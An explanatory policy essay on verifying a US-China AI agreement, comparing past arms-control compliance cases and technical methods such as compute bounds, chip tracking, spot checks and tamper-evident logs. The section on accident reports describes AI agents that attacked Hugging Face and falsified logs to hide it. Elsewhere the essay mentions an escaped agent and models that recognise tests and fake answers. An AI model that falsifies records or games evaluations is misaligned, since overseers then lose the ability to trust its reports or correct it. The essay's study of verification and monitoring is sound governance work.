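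The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The timing fits the idea that inspections had kept both sides in compliance, though relations had also worsened for many other reasons.

### The pledge on commercial hacking

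Days after Xi and Obama promised in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that he wasn't optimistic. But in June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful intrusions by groups based in China.

The fall is hard to credit to the pledge because it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Other events may have contributed, since the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and later threatened sanctions, and Xi was reorganising his armed forces. Some of the decline may also have been an illusion. If China moved the work from careless military units to more skilled hackers, American companies would have detected fewer break-ins even if the number had stayed the same.

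In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers the next month, and China denied the accusations. The trade war had begun by then, so Beijing may have felt it had less to lose.

Dismissing the pledge may have been wrong in 2016, but anyone who believed it completely would have been wrong by 2018. Washington risked little by accepting the pledge, since it only held off on sanctions that it could still impose later. The bigger danger was that companies would relax their defences.

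### The American exit from the Iran deal

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions it had lifted.

Iranians who had said the United States could not be relied on were right, although some Americans had warned them. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel the agreement "with the stroke of a pen."

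Beyond the question of compliance, Trump objected that some limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. His supporters could add that Iran had hidden nuclear sites before, which made its present good behaviour less reassuring. But these were mostly objections to the deal itself, and they had been just as strong when the United States agreed to it.

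After the United States left the deal, Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% the deal allowed and the roughly 90% typical of weapons. By leaving, the United States therefore lost a restraint on Iran that inspectors had been able to check.

China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal and saw directly how a change of president could undo an American promise. The strict inspections of Iran did not protect Iran from that.

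### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue for discounting Chinese offers altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank. They say China wants limits on AI for two reasons. First, it "intends to cheat": American courts and institutions would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. Second, China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They add that inspectors could not check compliance, because the same AI model can switch from legal work to helping with a hacking campaign within hours.

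The biological weapons case supports them. An authoritarian government signed a treaty, broke it on a huge scale and hid the violation for two decades, while the United States destroyed its own stocks. If AI is as hard to inspect as they think, this precedent should worry an American negotiator most.

Their other precedents are weaker. One is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles. They acknowledge that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so more suspicion of Germany's word would not have helped. They also cite the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. That record was real, but American complaints in the 1980s included the mistaken charge about test sizes. The INF Treaty does not fit their claim that arms control left the United States knowing less about the weapons it was meant to limit, because the treaty put American inspectors inside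 Soviet missile bases.

For China, they rely on trade agreements and name no arms control treaty that China has broken. American government reports have raised doubts about Chinese compliance in some areas, including biological research, so a stronger version of the argument might start there. The 2015 hacking pledge gives their argument some support. But a government that signed only to cheat would have had little reason to reduce its intrusions first, if the reduction was genuine.

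If China is behind, its interest in limits could mean that it plans to cheat or that it plans to comply with rules that suit it. Reagan refused to join the test moratorium because he thought the United States was behind, and an honest country in that position would usually rather catch up than accept a freeze. But it might still welcome a ceiling that stops the leader and leaves others room to catch up.

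American law also offers less assurance than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. American institutions may have prevented cheating while agreements were in effect, as they write, but the Iran deal was a political commitment, and no court stopped the president from leaving it. If a partner has already made concessions, withdrawing openly can harm it as much as cheating in secret.

### Why there is no rate of cheating

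The share of broken promises among these five cases is an unreliable estimate of how often governments cheat, because people remember these cases because something dramatic happened in them. Suppose that governments broke 20 of 100 agreements, and that historians wrote about 15 of the broken ones and 10 of the 80 that governments kept. Someone who read all the histories would think that governments cheated 60% of the time, when the true figure was 20%.

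Even a random sample of five would be too small to show much. If two of the five turned out to be broken, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Some cases are also hard to classify, and successful cheating looks like compliance until somebody exposes it. A careful scholar in 1978 might well have listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the successes.

The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions under which governments kept or broke their word:

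| Promise | Could others inspect? | How easy was a breach to hide? | Who at home opposed keeping it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet promise to give up biological weapons, 1972 | No | Easy | Weapons scientists and military officials | Moscow broke it in secret |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Partly, from 1986 | Hard, except for small tests | Probably the weapons laboratories | Moscow kept it, then ended it openly |
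| Soviet promise to destroy missiles, 1987 | Yes | Hard | Parts of the military | Moscow kept it |
| Chinese pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | No | Easy to hide the purpose, harder to hide the break-in | Probably agencies and firms that benefited | Intrusions fell, then returned |
| American promise of sanctions relief, 2015 | No need, since sanctions are public | Impossible | Most Republicans | Washington left openly |

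How easily a violation could be hidden does well at separating the Soviet cases where discounting was right from those where it was wrong. A biological weapons plant can pass for part of an ordinary drug or biotechnology industry, whereas a large nuclear explosion shakes instruments around the world. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes the biological problem in Russia. Whether there was inspection separates the cases about as well, but the two tend to occur together, so five cases cannot show which mattered more.

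Domestic politics helps to explain the rest. To close the biological programme, Gorbachev would have had to confront his military while he was losing his hold on power. Trump, by contrast, had campaigned against the Iran deal, most of his party opposed it, and he could leave without a vote in Congress. Inspection can deter a government from secretly breaking an agreement whose benefits it wants to keep, but it cannot stop a government that is willing to leave openly.

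The cases also do not prove that inspections made governments honest. A government is more willing to admit inspectors when it already plans to comply, so inspected promises might have a better record even if the inspectors changed nobody's behaviour. Still, the Soviet Union had refused for decades to let foreigners examine its most sensitive military sites, so Gorbachev's offer to admit them in 1985 was itself some evidence that he planned to comply.

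## Technical studies: what could be checked instead of believed

American scientists could check the Soviet pause in nuclear testing because seismometers can detect an underground explosion from hundreds of kilometres away. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, thinks no comparable check exists for AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He thought slowing down on those terms would be foolish.

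A month earlier, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) started from the same lack of trust and reached the opposite conclusion. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, grants that a pledge outsiders cannot check does little to reassure Washington. Dong adds that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them. Dong proposes building the means of checking first, as arms controllers did in the Cold War, so that the two sides need less trust.

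Sacks and Dong agree that promises are not enough. They disagree about whether anything better is available, and the answer varies with the claim.

### What an inspector would need

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as independently confirming how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. Governments also make claims about how much computing power they use and what they intend.

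| Claim | What an inspector would need | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model refuses dangerous requests | The model's weights (its trained parameters), or an account to query it | Few | In use now |
| A model passed certain tests before release | A way to run the tests on that exact model | The weights and the test questions | Small pilots |
| Nobody trained a model above a stated amount of computing | The number, location and running time of chips | The size and position of data centres | Partial, because some chips are hard to find |
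| A training run followed agreed rules | Records of code and data, and a way to catch false ones | Training methods, the core of a laboratory's business | Probably several years away |
| A government means well | Nothing that an inspector could see | None | No method |

### Open and closed models as evidence

The open-weight models that many Chinese companies publish are easier for foreigners to check than closed American ones. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards to see what the model could do without them, and others can repeat the work. With a closed model, even the developer's chosen evaluators usually get only "black box" access, according to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026). They can ask questions and read the answers, but they can't inspect the weights, the training data or the algorithms.

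Testers need to send many requests to find rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 requests of some kind. A tester who sends 300 requests has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who sends 3,000 has a 5% chance. Anyone who holds the weights can send 3,000. With a closed model, the developer decides how many requests a tester may send, and the tester has to trust that customers get the same model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the answers, though they think tests may be hard to recognise.

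This partly reverses the comparison of published test results, in which American laboratories did better. A listener should discount a Chinese laboratory's claim about an open-weight model less than the laboratory's disclosure record suggests, because anyone could test the model and expose a false claim. Open weights are good evidence, but releasing them is not necessarily safe, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

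American developers could make their safety claims easier to check by admitting independent evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to do. Chinese rules do not require this either. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may inspect a public service's training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a right to continuing access during development. Foreigners would therefore have to rely on the regulator's word as well as the company's.

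Before the September summit, the Chinese media account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that safety rules were equally effective for American companies, the Associated Press reported. This is a demand for verification, although the Chinese side had not offered the same.

Testing released weights still reveals nothing about unreleased systems. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products would miss secret uses such as large disinformation campaigns, cyber attacks or unsafe research.

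### Testing a model without handing it over

A developer who lets a rival's inspectors test an unreleased model risks leaking its weights. The inspectors also have secrets to protect, because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain some of the knowledge needed to make them, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, addresses both problems. The developer and the inspector first examine the program that will run the test on the model. The developer then supplies the model and the inspector supplies the test, both encrypted. The chip runs the program, releases only the result, and adds a digital signature to confirm which program produced it. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this in a demonstration. Harack thinks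 others could use it at scale today for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from a great power.

The record of hardware security supports his caution. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. In an earlier case, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. A Chinese or American intelligence agency would have far more people and money to spend on a frontier model.

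*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version that uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the file. Computers at the developer's data centre would produce commitments as they worked. The developer would later take the files themselves to a neutral data centre built and guarded by both governments. Computers there would check the files against the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

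Commitments are an old, reliable technique. The neutral data centre is harder, and Harack and colleagues say a plan for building one still has to be researched.

### A promise not to train above a limit

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. Researchers have studied one version of a pause most, a limit on computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that it might be better to restrict models according to a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, but the science behind such arguments is too immature. The amount of computing used in training therefore serves as a rough substitute.

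An inspector can set an upper bound on it with one multiplication:

*computing* = *number of chips* × *top speed of each chip* × *running time* × *utilisation*

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their top speed. It is always below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a country promises not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors count 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Running at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, these chips would perform 8.64 × 10^25 operations, which is below the limit. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 in that time and would need 289 days to reach the limit. A cautious inspector would still use 100% for the upper bound, since 40% is a guess about how efficiently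 the other side's engineers can use the chips.

The bound depends on an accurate chip count. If the inspectors can't rule out another 5,000 chips elsewhere, the maximum for 100 days rises to 1.3 × 10^26, which is over the limit. They could still argue that a violation is unlikely, because it would require 77% utilisation. But if they can't rule out another 20,000 chips, 39% utilisation would be enough, which an ordinary training run could reach.

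*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and identified the facilities that house 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, and a government would do better with its own intelligence agencies. But twenty thousand chips is only about 0.1% of the world's supply, so inspectors who had found 99.9% of the chips could still be missing enough to matter here.

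Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of inspection do. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that existed before the agreement began.

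The promise would also have to define what counts as an operation, because many chips perform about twice as many per second when they use less precise numbers. A fixed limit protects less over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), a model that needs 4 × 10^26 operations today would fit under the limit in two years.

The supply of chips also grows during a pause, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects two rivals that freeze the frontier. A country that cheats late in the pause can reach the frozen frontier faster than one that cheats early, so its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if the two countries do matching safety research that they can verify, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend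 on the example's assumptions, but they show why the cost of monitoring matters to whether a deal can last.

### Watching a training run

Counting a country's chips puts an upper limit on what it could have trained, but doesn't show how it trained anything. To check a rule such as "test the model for weapons knowledge at regular intervals", inspectors would need records of the training run and some way of detecting false records.

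Baker and colleagues give a detailed plan, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts, in a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The paper had not been through formal peer review. Inspectors would have to confirm both that what a country declares about its data centres is true and that it has left nothing out. A careful cheat will try to get past whichever check is weaker. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, their chance of catching such a cheat is 40%.

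This affects how reassuring a clean report should be. The listener from the theory section starts with a 0.40 probability that the rival is sincere and needs more than 0.5 to choose restraint. If insincere countries always cheat and inspectors never raise a false alarm, a clean report should raise the listener's belief to 0.93 when inspectors catch 95% of cheats, but to only 0.53 when they catch 40%.

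Baker and colleagues would overlap six methods so that one can catch what another misses:

- Security features inside the AI chips log what the chips do.
- Separate devices record data that passes between chips.
- Sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
- Whistleblower programmes let employees report violations.
- Inspectors interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies look for evidence on their own.

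The sensors work together with spot checks, in which inspectors repeat random pieces of the declared training run on computers they trust and see whether the results match. If 5% of the pieces are false, repeating 60 gives inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one false piece. Power readings help show whether the data centre did more work than it declared. A cheat might still invent pieces that pass the spot check, and researchers have no complete answer to this.

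The six methods differ greatly in how long they would take. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the most important new chip features are six to eight years or more away, because they would take 18 months to four years to develop and enough of the new chips would then take about four years to spread. Replacing old chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion, though some may not need replacing.

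Separate devices could be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months. The devices can be much simpler than AI chips, so older factories could make them and both sides could examine them. But precise readings might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design, so far only schematic, that would need far fewer devices because it records only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

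The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, and any of them might report a violation. But a government could limit a forbidden project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could already verify some agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project. Governments could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons are "very limited" now and would be only "limited" after the same effort. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen belongs to this last group.

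Sacks is therefore roughly right about a treaty to limit AI development that the two countries might sign tomorrow, but probably wrong if he means that nobody could ever check one. The five-year estimate deserves some caution because it comes from people who work on verification and assumes governments will want verification to succeed.

Engineering cannot make intentions visible. To address this, Patell and Guest suggest a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it difficult or impossible for a government to do what its rival fears. Inspectors could then check what the government is able to do, and its motives would matter less.

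### Safety research that rivals could share

If checking depends on tools that do not exist yet, Chinese and American researchers could help each other build them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what each government would risk by allowing this. Joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let someone plant a hidden flaw.

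A comparison of four areas of research finds the least risk in verification methods and in shared protocols such as safety standards. A method for proving how much computing a training run used does not make the next model better. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

The other two areas are riskier. Shared infrastructure, such as computing power for safety experiments, could also be used to train dangerous models. Evaluations may draw on secrets, since a serious test for nuclear or biological risks has to include some sensitive knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on either, and note that some software for running evaluations reveals little sensitive information.

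The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure how valuable low-risk cooperation would be. A shared safety standard might be easy to agree on because it requires little. The case for verification research is stronger, since each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped design. In a recent example, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western researchers wrote together about what the two countries could check and what the limits are.

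### Making an accident report believable

The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 also has a verification problem, because a government reporting an accident will usually depend on a company's records to know what happened. Those records may be false even if the company is honest, so the government could unknowingly mislead its rival. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

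Dong wants AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Every hour, a laboratory could send the other government a commitment to its agents' logs, a string that reveals nothing about their contents. After an intrusion, the laboratory would reveal the log for that hour, and the other government would check that it matched the commitment. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten the log since the laboratory sent the commitment. The log could still have been inaccurate from the start, so the recording equipment would have to be out of the agents' reach.

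The log should also include the instructions the agents received. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks, and the instructions are the most direct evidence of which occurred. But the instructions may contain secrets, such as the targets used in a cybersecurity test. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. A neutral body could read the instructions and report only whether the agents were told to carry out the intrusion.

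Neither government has defined an incident, so one might stay silent about an event that the other considered serious, and its silence would look like concealment. Bucknall and colleagues count a common definition of an AI incident among the safer things rivals could work on. Triolo adds that the channel would probably need its own technical staff. A diplomat can read out a message about an escaped agent but may not know which model it was or whether it is still running, which the other side will ask first.

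### Whether checking needs trust first

Verification cannot entirely replace trust, because whoever makes the equipment could tamper with it. Sensors could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. An inspector cannot fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to take some features of an American chip on faith, as would the United States with a Chinese one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner in designing a verification tool could build in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. The Chinese diplomats Xiao Qian describes, who prefer to establish trust first, could fairly say that engineers share this preference when they ask for a secure supply chain.

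The usual reply is that relying on the equipment takes much less trust than relying on a promise. Both sides can use the same simple, published design, take apart random samples, pay outsiders to look for flaws, and accompany each other's inspectors. They can also begin where a failure would do little harm. Harack would start with existing tools and commercial models, and keep state secrets out until stronger tools are ready.

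*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial. Owners of restricted chips would show auditors around a data centre by video, with the auditors directing the camera, and the experience could later support an international agreement. The methods are fairly well established, but export controls are an awkward place to begin with China, because a Chinese company would see the auditors as enforcers of controls it resents, and China would gain no way to check anything in the United States. A more even first step would be for each country to let the other test one commercial model before its release.

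Small steps also have a limit, because a country could pass every early inspection honestly while running a secret project elsewhere. Its rival would learn that the tools work long before it learned whether the whole country was keeping its word. Governments can make some preparations without an agreement. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. Otherwise a government that wanted to prove its AI was safe might have to refuse inspectors because of the other equipment in the building.
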